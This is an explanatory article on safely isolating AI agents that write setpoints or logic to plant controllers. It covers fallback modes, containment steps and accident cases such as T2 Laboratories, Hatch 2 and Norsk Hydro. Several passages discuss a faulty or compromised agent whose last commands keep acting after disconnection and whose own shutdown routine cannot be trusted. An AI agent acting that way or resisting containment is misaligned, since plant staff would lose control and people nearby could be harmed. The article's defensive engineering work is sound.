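# Isolating AI agents that act on industrial equipment without causing physical hazards

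## AI agents on the plant floor and what isolating one means

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes. It includes the control systems of refineries, paper mills and power stations, and NIST, the US standards institute, also counts building automation, transport systems and physical access control. OT has mostly run on fixed programs, where an engineer writes the logic and the machine repeats it. Companies are beginning to add AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools or control interfaces. An agent's runtime, the computing environment in which its software runs, may be a distant data centre or a server beside the control room.

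An AI agent may act on a bad sensor reading or an invented fact, or an attacker may take control of it. The plant's staff will then want to limit what it can do. Any measure that does this, from withdrawing a single permission to shutting the agent down, is containment. Isolation is the form of containment that cuts an agent's connection to the systems it acts on. On an office network, isolation often does little harm because it usually only leaves work unfinished. In a plant, a burner may keep firing at the rate the agent last set, with nothing left to lower it. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the equipment and what engineers configured it to do when commands stop.

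### The layers of plant control

IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes a chain that runs from sensors through controllers to actuators. Sensors turn temperature, pressure, flow or level into electrical signals, and actuators turn a controller's signal into the movement of a valve, damper or pump. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed, repeated cycle. It suits fast on-off work such as a bottling line. A distributed control system (DCS) is a network of controllers and operator stations that runs a continuous process, for example in a refinery.

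Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort this equipment into levels, from field devices up to the company's business network. The table below condenses the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. The table's examples of AI include both established and potential uses.

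| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | DCS, supervisory software, operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
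| 3, site-wide systems | Production management, historical data stores | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of plant data |

AI agents appear by name only in the bottom row. According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, while language models are typically used at the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

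The table has no row for the safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate system that brings a process to a safe state when it reaches a dangerous limit. A safe state is a condition of the equipment that keeps the identified hazard under control, and it need not be a full stop. IBM describes dedicated sensors that monitor critical limits, such as the pressure in a steam line, and set off alarms or shutdowns. An automatic shutdown by a protective system is called a trip. A properly separate SIS has its own sensors and logic, so it can act without the DCS or an agent.

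### Four roles for an agent

The effect of isolating an agent depends on its job, and is mildest when the agent only reads data. CISA gives an example in which maintenance software has read-only access to plant data, and it prefers designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI persistent access into the network. Isolating such an agent moves no valves, but the plant loses some warning of trouble. That loss can matter if operators have come to depend on the warnings, and CISA lists such dependence among the risks of AI, along with the erosion of manual skills. Still, the damage is indirect, and people usually have time to compensate.

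An advising agent recommends an action and an operator decides whether to take it. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) gives a typical case in which an agent finds that a machine's failures correlate with the number of cycles it has run rather than the time elapsed, and recommends a new maintenance schedule. If someone isolates this agent, its last recommendation may stay on a screen after it is out of date. That is a reason to clear it, although it still can't affect the equipment unless a person acts on it.

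An agent directly influences control when it writes setpoints, the target values, such as temperatures, that a controller tries to maintain. The controller acts on a setpoint regardless of where it came from. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Careless isolation can also cause problems quickly, because if a process needs a new setpoint every few minutes, the agent's last one will be out of date within minutes.

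An agent that changes control logic edits the program inside the PLC or DCS. These edits stay in the controller after the agent is disconnected, so isolation stops further edits but doesn't undo earlier ones. The worst time to isolate the agent is halfway through a change. For example, an agent might disable an interlock (a rule that blocks a dangerous action) to test a new sequence, then lose its connection before restoring it. The plant would then keep running without that protection.

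### One setpoint on its way to the valve

Take a fired heater, a furnace that burns gas to heat oil flowing through tubes, and an agent that adjusts its outlet temperature. The numbers here are invented. The agent calculates that 355 °C would suit the present feed better than 350 °C, and sends the new value. A write gateway, a plant-side component that checks and forwards, or refuses, an agent's commands, may inspect it on the way. The DCS stores 355 in an input reserved for outside computers, and the heater's temperature loop takes it up as the setpoint. From there the arithmetic is conventional. The loop compares the setpoint with the measurement and computes an output:

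$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}, \qquad e(t) = SP - PV(t)$$

$SP$ is the setpoint, $PV$ is the measured temperature, $e$ is the gap between them, and the three $K$ are constants that engineers tune for the heater. The three terms respond to the gap's size, its accumulated history and its rate of change, hence the name proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The output $u$ sets how far the fuel valve opens. When it opens further, more gas burns and the temperature rises, and the loop repeats the calculation.

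The agent supplied only $SP$ in that formula. If someone isolates the agent a second later, $SP$ stays at 355 and the rest keeps changing. If the fuel gas becomes richer and pushes the heater to 360 °C, $e$ turns negative and the loop starts to close the valve. The local control loop keeps working without the agent, which is enough to make isolation uneventful for many processes.

It is not enough everywhere. Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure*, a page from a device manual, describes two modes in which a loop can accept commands from an outside computer. In RCas (remote cascade), the computer supplies the setpoint, as in the heater example. In ROut (remote output), it supplies $u$ directly, bypassing the calculation. If an agent disappears while writing $u$, the valve stays at a fixed opening, and no loop corrects it until the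 controller changes mode.

Commands that an agent has already sent can also take effect after it is isolated. If a message queue sits between the runtime and the plant, a command sent before the cut may arrive after it. In Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)*, a single command can start a built-in ramp that moves the setpoint to a new target over a chosen number of seconds. The ramp runs in the controller, so it presumably continues after the agent is cut off. Whoever isolates an agent therefore has to empty the queue or give each command an expiry time, and check for a ramp in progress.

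The SIS limits stay in force throughout, provided the agent never had write access to the SIS. If the heater reaches the temperature limit, the SIS trips the heater, whether the bad setpoint came from an agent, an operator or an intruder.

### When the commands stop

A setpoint stored in a controller does not show whether the computer that sent it is still running. Control systems can use a watchdog timer, which triggers a preset response when an expected signal stops arriving. On Yokogawa's loop, engineers set a time limit for renewing the remote setpoint. If the computer misses it, the input's status changes to "bad" and the loop "sheds", meaning it drops to a mode the engineers chose beforehand. In cascade mode, another loop supplies the setpoint. In automatic mode, the loop works towards a locally entered setpoint, and in manual mode it stops calculating and an operator sets the output.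 Emerson's DCS has a similar function, according to a reply in the user-forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, but only if the time limit is above zero. This implies that at zero the old setpoint stays in place.

Yokogawa offers each fallback in two versions. With "normal return", the loop's target mode remains remote, so the outside computer regains control once its data are good again. This is convenient after a network fault, but it is a security weakness if the agent is compromised, because any reconnection, even an accidental one, restores the agent's control of the heater. "No return" also changes the target mode. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* include a comparable option, a latch that keeps the fallback in place until someone resets it.

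Engineers also choose which setpoint the loop uses when the incoming one fails. Under "hold last value", equipment keeps following the last command it received. Rockwell Automation's controller can do this, move to a preset setpoint, or adopt the last measured value as the new target. The third option stops the loop from moving any further towards the agent's setpoint, so a heater that has reached 352 °C on its way to 355 would stay near 352. Beckhoff's *Behavior in the event of communication errors* describes a controller for power-generating plants that can use either a default or the last valid setpoint. The controller saves the last setpoint and restores it after a restart, so rebooting would not clear a bad one.

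Removing power is a cruder response. Each valve then moves to the position engineers selected for a loss of power, which *Commissioning Control Systems* (Blevins and McMillan, 2011) calls fail open or fail closed. Fuel valves normally fail closed, and cooling-water valves normally fail open. The unit shuts down regardless of its condition at the time.

Holding the last value has damaged equipment. According to a column in the trade magazine Control, a controller at an unnamed plant stopped executing its algorithms while its output cards still had power. The cards held their last values, which kept the fuel valves of a fired heater in place, and the heater overheated and needed extensive repairs. The plant had no AI agent, and the failure occurred one layer below where most agents would operate, freezing the output $u$ and not just the setpoint $SP$. An agent that writes setpoints to a working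 loop could not cause this kind of accident merely by going offline, but one that writes outputs could.

The columnist in Control still leans towards holding the last output. The process may then stay steady, drift away from its limit or drift towards it, so the columnist reasons that about one case in three ends in a hazard and that shutting down would trip the plant needlessly in the other two. These proportions are a guess. The argument about needless trips is stronger, because sudden shutdowns and restarts strain equipment and put people through procedures they seldom practise. Venting a steam system in midwinter can leave a crew thawing out the plant for a week. Ed Marszal, a safety-systems consultant whom the columnist asked, would set all controllers to hold the last valid output.

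The case for holding the last value depends on that value being valid. When a server crashes, the last command was probably a good one. When staff isolate an agent because it is faulty or compromised, its last command is highly suspect, and holding it keeps the equipment under the agent's influence. A preset value, or the last setpoint that an operator approved, looks like the better default in that situation, as long as it fits the present state of the process. A value that suits full production may be wrong during start-up.

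Handing the loop to a person carries its own risk. In Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), John Rezabek describes a refinery start-up in which a heater's measured temperature went off the top of its scale. By default, the loop switched to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the change of mode, and the heater nearly burnt out. A suspect measurement triggered this fallback, whereas with an agent the trigger would be lost commands, but operators could likewise be given control without knowing it.

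Displays can make this worse. In the forum thread *DC block feedback status handling*, a user of Emerson's DCS reports that pump drives stop when they lose communication, but the operator's screen holds the last good value and still shows the pumps running. Before relying on any fallback, a plant needs to know how each layer below the agent will respond to a lost link.

### Containment in order of disruption

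Staff who distrust an agent have gentler options than isolation, and one that is harsher. From the least disruptive to the most:

1. Refuse one action. The write gateway or an operator rejects a command that breaks a limit. The agent stays connected and the previous setpoint stays in force.
2. Switch to advisory mode, in which the agent may recommend actions but cannot carry them out. An operator now decides on every change.
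3. Hand over to the fallback controller, the conventional controller or procedure that takes over when the plant removes the agent.
4. Isolate the agent, so that it can no longer reach the equipment at all.
5. Stop the equipment, by an orderly shutdown if there is time and by a trip if there is not.

Handover comes before isolation so that the equipment already has a working source of setpoints when the agent is disconnected. In more general terms, CISA recommends fail-safe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, and thresholds for doing so. A trigger is a condition that starts a defined containment step. How many steps staff have time to take one at a time depends on the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the hazardous event if no protective action follows.

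The order is a default, and an attack can justify skipping steps. Advisory mode, for instance, restrains a compromised agent only if the plant's side of the connection discards its commands, because an intruder who controls the runtime can override any setting inside it. Control's columnist writes that engineers in conventional plants cannot count the basic control system as a layer of protection against a hazard when a malfunction of that system is the root cause. By the same logic, they should not count an agent's own shutdown routine as protection against the agent.

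CISA points out that some OT devices now contain AI features that may need an internet connection to function. A plant that closes its whole internet link to isolate one agent could also disable those devices.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate decisions based on different evidence. Whether to stop the agent depends on how far anyone can still trust the software, while whether to stop the process depends on temperatures, pressures and the state of the equipment. A security analyst who finds that someone has stolen an agent's credentials has good grounds to isolate it, but probably doesn't know whether the heater can safely shut down at that moment. The control-room operator can judge the heater, but probably doesn't know whether the agent has been compromised. A single button for both would make the analyst hesitate, since pressing it halts production, and would sometimes trip a plant that had nothing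 physically wrong with it. Tripping the heater also leaves the agent connected, so it can send a restart command unless something blocks it.

### What industry runs today

Few plants seem to have AI agents that act on equipment without a person deciding first. Krans and Idzikowski, of the engineering firm ACS, place most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor conditions and flag anomalies but leave decisions to people. They expect agents that rewrite control logic in real time only in the longer term, and expect human oversight to persist in high-risk plants even then. This is the judgement of two practitioners, who give no count of sites. They also report that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from their organisations, so a company's official inventory may not list everything its agents can reach.

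Vendors are promising more. In October 2026 Schneider Electric (2026) announced "Industrial AI Agents at the Edge" with the chip designer NVIDIA and the computer maker HPE. The agents run on computers near the plant, and the first ones cover control system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use. According to Schneider Electric, the monitoring agents recommend or initiate corrective actions, the cybersecurity agents recommend or execute response measures, and the energy agents recommend or implement adjustments. These descriptions include both agents that only advise, which staff can disconnect whenever they like, and agents that control equipment, whose last command continues to act on the plant after the agent is disconnected.

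The agents are a future addition at the customer in the announcement, the pulp, paper and packaging producer CMPC Chile. For three years it has used Schneider Electric's monitoring system to track the health of its control systems, servers and network switches. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that personnel are to stay in control of critical decisions. Schneider Electric does not explain in the announcement what the equipment would do if an agent lost its connection. Autonomous control exists elsewhere, in the learning controllers at the chemical company ENEOS Materials and in Google's data centres, but each of these specialised systems runs only one process.

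Neither CISA nor Krans and Idzikowski describe a case in which isolating an AI agent injured anyone or damaged equipment. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because neither set out to collect incidents. The lack of cases could also mean that few agents have the authority to write to equipment. Evidence of physical harm has to come from conventional plants, where cooling, controllers and computer networks have failed with no AI involved.

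## Loss of cooling at T2 Laboratories in 2007

T2 Laboratories was a chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, with 12 employees and one main product, a petrol additive called MCMT. On 19 December 2007 its reactor lost cooling partway through a batch and exploded, killing four people. The plant had no AI, but its process was dangerous if left alone, because something had to keep adding cooling water for part of every batch. If staff cut off an AI agent that controls a cooling valve, they could create the same danger.

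### How the batch ran away

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, gives the fullest account in its final report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). T2 made MCMT in three steps inside one 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) vessel. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound, MCPD, in a solvent called diglyme, giving off hydrogen and heat.

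The operator had to heat the mixture to get the reaction going. At about 149 °C he turned the heating off, because the reaction now supplied its own heat, and at about 182 °C he started a cooling program in the control system. The program injected water intermittently into a jacket around the reactor, according to how fast the temperature was rising. The water boiled, and the steam carried the heat away through an open pipe.

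When the CSB had the recipe tested in a laboratory, a second reaction appeared above about 199 °C, between sodium and the solvent. In sealed test cells the temperature then rose by as much as 1,300 °C per minute, and the cells burst. T2 normally ran the first step at about 177 °C, 22 °C below the onset of this reaction, and the margin was only 17 °C at the point where the operator started the cooling. *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*, a teaching page from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, gives a general rule of staying at least 100 °C below the onset of such a reaction. T2's two owners probably did not know about the second reaction.

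The operator began the company's 175th batch at about 7:30 am and started heating it at about 11:00. At 1:23 pm he had a colleague phone the owners to report a cooling problem. One of the owners, a chemical engineer, came to the control room, went out to the reactor, warned employees that he expected a fire, and returned to the control room. The reactor burst at 1:33 pm. The owner and the operator died in the control room, 50 feet from the vessel, and two other operators died as they were leaving the reactor area. The explosion injured another 32 people, 28 of them members of the public at neighbouring businesses. The CSB estimated that the blast was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT.

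The investigators never identified the part that failed. They ruled out contamination, wrong quantities and excess heating, which left insufficient cooling as the only credible cause. The water supply valve might have stuck shut or the drain valve might have stuck open. The compressed air that moved the valves might have failed, mineral scale might have blocked a pipe, or the temperature reading might have been wrong. Any one of these faults could have disabled the cooling because T2 had no duplicate equipment. The company also ran cooling components until they broke, and the drain valve had failed at least once since 2006.

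The remaining protections did not help. T2 had a second water source on site, but the operator could not start using it quickly. Under earlier procedures, operators were supposed to fully open the supply valve and a manual bypass if cooling failed, but the version in use that day had no instructions for a loss of cooling. The last protection was a rupture disk, a plate that bursts at a set pressure to vent a vessel. T2 had sized it for the hydrogen that a normal batch produces, and employees said it was set at 400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). According to the CSB, a relief device of any size at that setting would probably not have saved the reactor once the second reaction began. If the same disk had been set at 75 psig, it would probably have opened during the first reaction, and the boiling liquid would have carried away heat and reactants.

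T2 also had earlier warnings, as three of its first ten batches overheated unexpectedly. In 2005 it enlarged the batch by a third, with no recorded analysis of how this would affect cooling. Similar accidents had happened elsewhere. The CSB had earlier counted 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, which killed 108 people, and 35% of the accidents were runaway reactions.

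The accident at T2 is comparable to isolating an AI agent in its physics, because a reactor that makes its own heat will warm up if cooling falls short for any reason. The causes are much less alike. The CSB found no evidence that T2's control system malfunctioned, so the fault was probably in the water supply, the valves or the jacket, and a better controller could not have repaired it. Isolating an agent leaves the water supply and valves intact, so something else can operate them. Staff can sometimes also choose when to isolate the agent, for instance by waiting until a batch has passed its hottest step.

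### Process safety time

The process safety time limits how long a plant can go without a control action it needs, but published definitions differ on when that time ends. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, follows the international standard IEC 61508 and defines the period as lasting until the hazardous event itself. *The Importance of Time*, from Analog Devices, quotes another part of the standard, which ends the period earlier, at the deadline for completing the protective action.

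That difference mattered at T2. Ten minutes passed between the phone call and the explosion, but the cooling had failed at some unknown time before the call, and the explosion probably became unavoidable some time before the reactor burst. Ten minutes is therefore not T2's process safety time under either definition, and under the second, much of it may have come too late to count.

The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a trade magazine for refinery engineers, divides the process safety time into two parts. The first runs from the failure until the process reaches the trip setting, and the second is the time left for the protective system to act. Even when the process safety time is long, the protective system has little time to act if nearly all of it passes before the trip.

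### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that an agent controls the cooling of a batch reactor and staff isolate it. None of the figures below come from T2. The reactor and its contents have a heat capacity of 12,500 kJ/K, meaning that 12,500 kJ of heat warms them by one degree. The reaction releases 500 kW at the moment of isolation, and the release doubles with every 10 K of warming. A dangerous second reaction starts 30 K higher. The agent had been increasing the cooling as the reaction sped up, and had reached 400 kW. The temperature follows

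$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{\text{heat released} - \text{heat removed}}{\text{heat capacity}}$$

Let $x$ be the rise in temperature since isolation and $q$ the heat removed, in kW. One kW is one kJ per second, so the time in seconds to use up the margin is

$$t = \int_0^{30} \frac{12{,}500}{500 \cdot 2^{x/10} - q}\,dx$$

If isolation closes the cooling valve, $q = 0$ and

$$t = 25\int_0^{30} 2^{-x/10}\,dx = \frac{250}{\ln 2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{8}\right) \approx 316 \text{ s} \approx 5.3 \text{ minutes}$$

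If the equipment instead holds the last value, $q$ stays at 400. Substituting $u = 2^{x/10}$, which runs from 1 to 8, gives

$$t = \frac{250}{\ln 2}\int_1^8 \frac{du}{u(u - 0.8)} = \frac{250}{0.8 \ln 2}\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 678 \text{ s} \approx 11.3 \text{ minutes}$$

The same integrals, stopped at 10 K and 20 K, show how the time is distributed.

| Rise since isolation | Heat released | Time with valve closed | Time with cooling frozen at 400 kW |
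|---|---|---|---|
| 10 K | 1,000 kW | 3.0 min | 8.3 min |
| 20 K | 2,000 kW | 4.5 min | 10.4 min |
| 30 K | 4,000 kW | 5.3 min | 11.3 min |

Holding the last value roughly doubles the time, which could be enough for an operator to take over. It is still not a safe state, because the reactor needed 500 kW of cooling at the moment of isolation and more with every degree after that, while the valve, held in position, supplied only 400 kW. The temperature at first climbs by about half a degree a minute, which is easy to dismiss as drift, but the last 10 K take less than a minute.

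Holding the cooling at exactly 500 kW would balance the heat only until something disturbed the reactor. If the reactor then warmed by one degree, it would use up the rest of the margin in about 15 minutes.

A fallback controller has to act well before the margin runs out. If the cooling system can remove at most 1,000 kW, the reaction produces heat faster than the system can remove it once the temperature has risen 10 K. A controller that takes over after that point can still lose control of the reaction, even with the valve fully open. It therefore has to take over within 3.0 minutes in the first case and 8.3 minutes in the second.

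Holding the last value gives an automatic trip almost no extra time to work. With the trip set at 20 K above the starting temperature, the protective system has 45 seconds left if the valve closed and 53 seconds if the cooling stayed at its last value. Nearly all of the extra six minutes comes before the trip point, when people and a fallback controller can use it.

The model assumes a uniform temperature and a constant heat capacity. It also ignores reactant being used up, heat lost through the walls and water still boiling in the jacket after the valve shuts, all of which would lengthen the real times. Hot spots would shorten them, and a slow sensor would leave less time to respond. Holding a valve's position also does not keep $q$ perfectly constant, because a hotter vessel loses more heat to the same flow of water. That effect would have to exceed about 35 kW per degree to steady this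 reactor from a balanced start.

With intermittent cooling like T2's, the effect of holding the last command to the water valve would depend on exactly when someone isolated the agent. If the last command was "open", holding it floods the jacket, and if it was "closed", holding it stops the cooling.

### Whether a local loop and a safety system are enough

A process engineer could fairly object that losing the agent should be harmless, because no competent plant would leave a reactor in this position. A local temperature loop would take over the valve, and the SIS would act if the loop failed.

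This is right for many processes. If the invented reactor had a local loop that took over at once with 1,000 kW of cooling available, the loop would measure the temperature rise, open the valve and easily outpace a reaction releasing 500 kW. An SIS with its own sensor and its own means of cooling or venting would back up the loop, acting early enough to finish its work. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the process industry's standard for such systems, is meant to ensure that a plant can trust the SIS to achieve or maintain a safe state. An agent that only fine-tunes the setpoint of such a loop can be cut off at almost any time, and the plant will lose only some efficiency.

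The fallback setpoint still has to match the stage of the batch, because T2's mixture needed heating in the late morning and cooling soon afterwards.

Shared equipment is a harder problem. In several of the failures the CSB considered possible, an agent, a local loop and an SIS could all have signalled for water and received none, because they would have depended on the same pipe, valve or compressed air. A faulty sensor would have given a false temperature to every system that used it. The 2003 edition of the standard, IEC (2003), has a clause on preventing such common-cause and dependent failures. Isolating the agent can also create such a failure. If staff disconnect it by switching off a network device that also carries the reactor's temperature signal, they disable the local loop too.

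The SIS also needs an effective action to take. Many trips stop the flow of fuel or raw material. At T2, the heating was already off and all the reactants for that step were in the vessel, so closing the heating or feed valves would have changed nothing. Only cooling or early venting could have helped. T2's reactor had a rupture disk for venting, but its pressure setting was so high that it opened too late.

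People can also bypass a working safeguard. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) describes the 2004 explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illinois, which killed five people. An interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve shut while the reactor was under pressure, but a previous owner had added a bypass for emergencies. An operator who was cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one and used the bypass there. Before staff rely on the SIS to protect the plant while they remove an agent, they need to check that neither a person nor the agent has bypassed any part of it.

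Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, draws on a database of about 1,000 major incidents and lists missing alarms for high temperature or loss of cooling among the most frequent design faults. He also cautions more generally that operators should treat alarms and automatic shutdowns as a backup and not rely on them completely. By that standard, a plan for isolating an agent should not depend on the SIS to control the consequences. The local loop should be in control before the agent is disconnected, as in the containment steps, so that the SIS does not have to act.

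### The risk in shutting down and starting again

Even after a trip that works as designed, the plant still has to be restarted. In a safety digest, the CSB calls startups and shutdowns significantly more hazardous than normal operation. It supports this with two figures, both of which have an awkward history.

Incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation, according to a figure the CSB took from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body. The book relied on a 1992 compilation of large property losses. *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers, says that half of refinery incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, and that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in such operations. The article cites papers that Duguid published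 in 1998 for the data.

In Duguid's larger database, a slightly lower share of incidents, 45%, happened outside normal operation, ranging from 37% to 50% depending on the period. If the 10% estimate is also right, the hourly rate of incidents outside normal operation is about seven times the normal rate. But Duguid's category includes maintenance and abnormal operation, and the ExxonMobil engineers count even a runaway reaction as a transient operation. Some of these incidents are therefore in the category because something had already gone wrong, and they are weak evidence of how dangerous it is when staff choose to shut down.

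Insurers' figures support this. According to Clarke, who works for the insurer Swiss Re, failures of operation were the main cause of 57% of large losses in oil, gas and petrochemicals, and 63% of those occurred during transient operations, most often startup. Operating failures during transient operations therefore caused about 36% of all the losses. The percentages come from a 2016 analysis, which *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017) describes as covering 100 losses over 20 years. The analysis selected accidents by cost, so it could miss one that killed people but caused little damage.

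A narrower count gives a much smaller share. CSB (2005) found that three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998, or 8%, happened during the startup of continuous process equipment, though those three killed 22 people. None of these sources gives the probability that a single trip or restart ends in an accident. An expert answering readers' questions in Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* knew of no one who logs general statistics on shutdowns and startups. There is good evidence that these periods are riskier, but any particular estimate of how many times riskier is poorly supported.

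The reasons are easier to establish. According to the CSB, many things happen at once during a startup, and operators run many normally automatic systems by hand. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' bulletin *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) also lists inexact instructions, valves in the wrong position, tired staff and pressure to resume production. Operators also get little practice with emergencies, since at a reliable plant they may work for years without seeing one.

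Two accidents in the CSB's digest are closely relevant to removing an agent. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia after an outage during which it had replaced the control system. The company had not tested and calibrated the equipment or adequately trained its operators on the new controls. A runaway reaction burst a vessel and killed two people. The unit had no AI agent, but operators would be similarly unprepared if a plant restarted on a fallback controller they had seldom used.

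The other accident happened in 2002 at First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi, where a distillation column had been shut down for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside. Staff thought they had isolated the column, but steam leaked through manual valves and heated the chemical until it exploded, injuring three workers. A stopped process can still heat up, so someone has to keep monitoring its temperature and pressure after both the agent and the equipment are off.

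These risks justify avoiding needless trips but not delaying a necessary one. Clarke recommends that companies never penalise operators for shutting down a unit when its condition has become too unclear for comfort. That advice works best early, since by the time T2's operator asked for help, the reactor was generating its own heat and he had no switch that would stop it.

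## The Hatch reactor shutdown of 2008 and the Norsk Hydro attack of 2019

The trouble in these two cases started in the computers, unlike at T2, where the physical means of cooling failed. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, United States, a software update wiped data that a control system needed, and the reactor shut down automatically. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, shut down its own network to stop an attack, and most of its plants kept producing. Neither case involved an AI agent, but both are relevant to two things a plant needs to know before it isolates one: which equipment uses the agent's data, and whether anyone can do the agent's work by hand.

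### How a reboot tripped a reactor

Hatch 2 is a boiling water reactor. Water boils in the vessel that holds the fuel, the steam drives a turbine, and pumps return the condensed steam to the vessel as feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the water level in the vessel falls, and any fuel left uncovered can overheat.

On 7 March 2008, an engineer from Southern Company, which managed the Hatch plant's technology, installed an update on a computer on the business network. According to *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), this computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update synchronised the data on the two systems. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system as well. The missing data registered as a drop in cooling water, so safety systems shut down the reactor.

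The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), however, contains the plant's own account, given less than three hours after the trip, of a real loss of water. The reactor was at full power when its feedwater failed. It tripped when the water level had fallen to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark, and the level kept falling, to about 60 inches below zero. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so roughly 90 inches (2.3 metres) of water still covered it. Two emergency systems had started at 35 inches below zero, and they refilled the vessel.

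The plant did not yet know why the feedwater had failed. The two accounts are consistent if the reset data made the control system cut the feedwater, so that the safety systems responded to a water level that really was falling. This link is an inference. If it is correct, the trip was necessary, whereas if the only fault was a false reading, the trip was needless.

Carrie Phillips, a Southern Company spokeswoman, told Krebs that technicians knew some computers on the business and control networks could exchange data in both directions. They had found this while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet dealt with it. The engineer, however, did not know that the new software synchronised the machines, or that rebooting one would reset the other. The plant later physically removed all network connections between the affected servers.

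An AI agent could be in the same position as the Hatch computer, which was used for monitoring. Isolating an agent that only monitors equipment should move no valves, provided that data can't flow from the agent back to the control system. For example, an agent might monitor pump vibration and store its results in a shared database. If a controller reads even one value from that database, the agent affects the equipment, even if it was only meant to monitor it.

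The comparison is weaker for disconnection itself, because nobody disconnected the Hatch computer. If someone had unplugged its network cable, the control system might have kept its old values and continued running. Restarting an agent could likewise do more harm than disconnecting it.

### The price of a shutdown that went well

The trip worked. All the control rods entered the core, no safety relief valve opened, and the plant removed the remaining heat through its condenser. Phillips said the malfunction never endangered the plant.

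Even so, the reactor was off for 48 hours. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant whom Krebs interviewed, estimated that a utility in this position pays about $1 million a day for replacement electricity, or about $2 million in this case. He was more worried that every automatic shutdown relies on safety systems, any of which could fail.

The regulator's records give this worry some support. The flow from one of the two emergency systems, high-pressure coolant injection, oscillated until operators took manual control. In *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also faulted the plant for leaving water in that system's lubricating oil. The water corroded the turbine controls, and the system was out of service during unplanned repairs. The regulator rated the safety significance as very low and did not link the corrosion to the oscillation. Even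 so, on the day of the trip the reactor needed this equipment because of an update to an office computer. It then had to restart, with the hazards already described.

Weiss also pointed out that the Hatch shutdown is public knowledge because the nuclear regulator documents all unusual events. Other industries have no such practice, so he expected that similar failures there had gone unreported.

### Norsk Hydro cuts its network

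Norsk Hydro had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries when attackers struck on 19 March 2019. The attackers had been in its network since December, when an employee opened an infected attachment from a customer. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, ransomware began encrypting the company's files around midnight in Oslo, and two hours passed before a worker at an operations centre in Hungary realised what was happening. The worker followed a scripted procedure and took the whole network offline. By then the attack had disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs.

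Hydro had a good reason to cut everything. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) reports that the attackers had captured administrators' credentials and were sending out the ransomware from Hydro's own domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts and computers across a network. This meant they could command the whole network as long as it was up.

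At least one plant had a little warning. Hydro's vice president for risk management phoned Michael Hammer, who runs the aluminium plant at Cressona, Pennsylvania, and told him to "print out as much stuff as you possibly can" before the servers went off. The call was a crude attempt to set up a fallback before isolation. When Hammer arrived, workers were already unplugging computers.

Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of media relations, told Briggs the company feared that heavy machinery losing power in an uncontrolled way can seriously injure people, and that sudden stoppages can release emissions. But Hydro had cut data connections and left the machines' power on. In its own update on 19 March, the first day of the attack, Hydro (2019) said it had isolated all plants and operations, was switching to manual work as far as possible, and had had no safety-related incidents.

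### Why smelters ran and presses stopped

The effects differed sharply between business areas, as the update of 19 March and Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 22* show.

| Business area | 19 March | 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Normal | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina (ore and its refining) | Normal | Normal |
| Primary metal (smelting) | Normal, with more manual work in Norway | Normal, with more manual work |
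| Rolled products | Lost connection to production systems | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded products | Lost connection to production systems, several plants stopped | About 50% of capacity |

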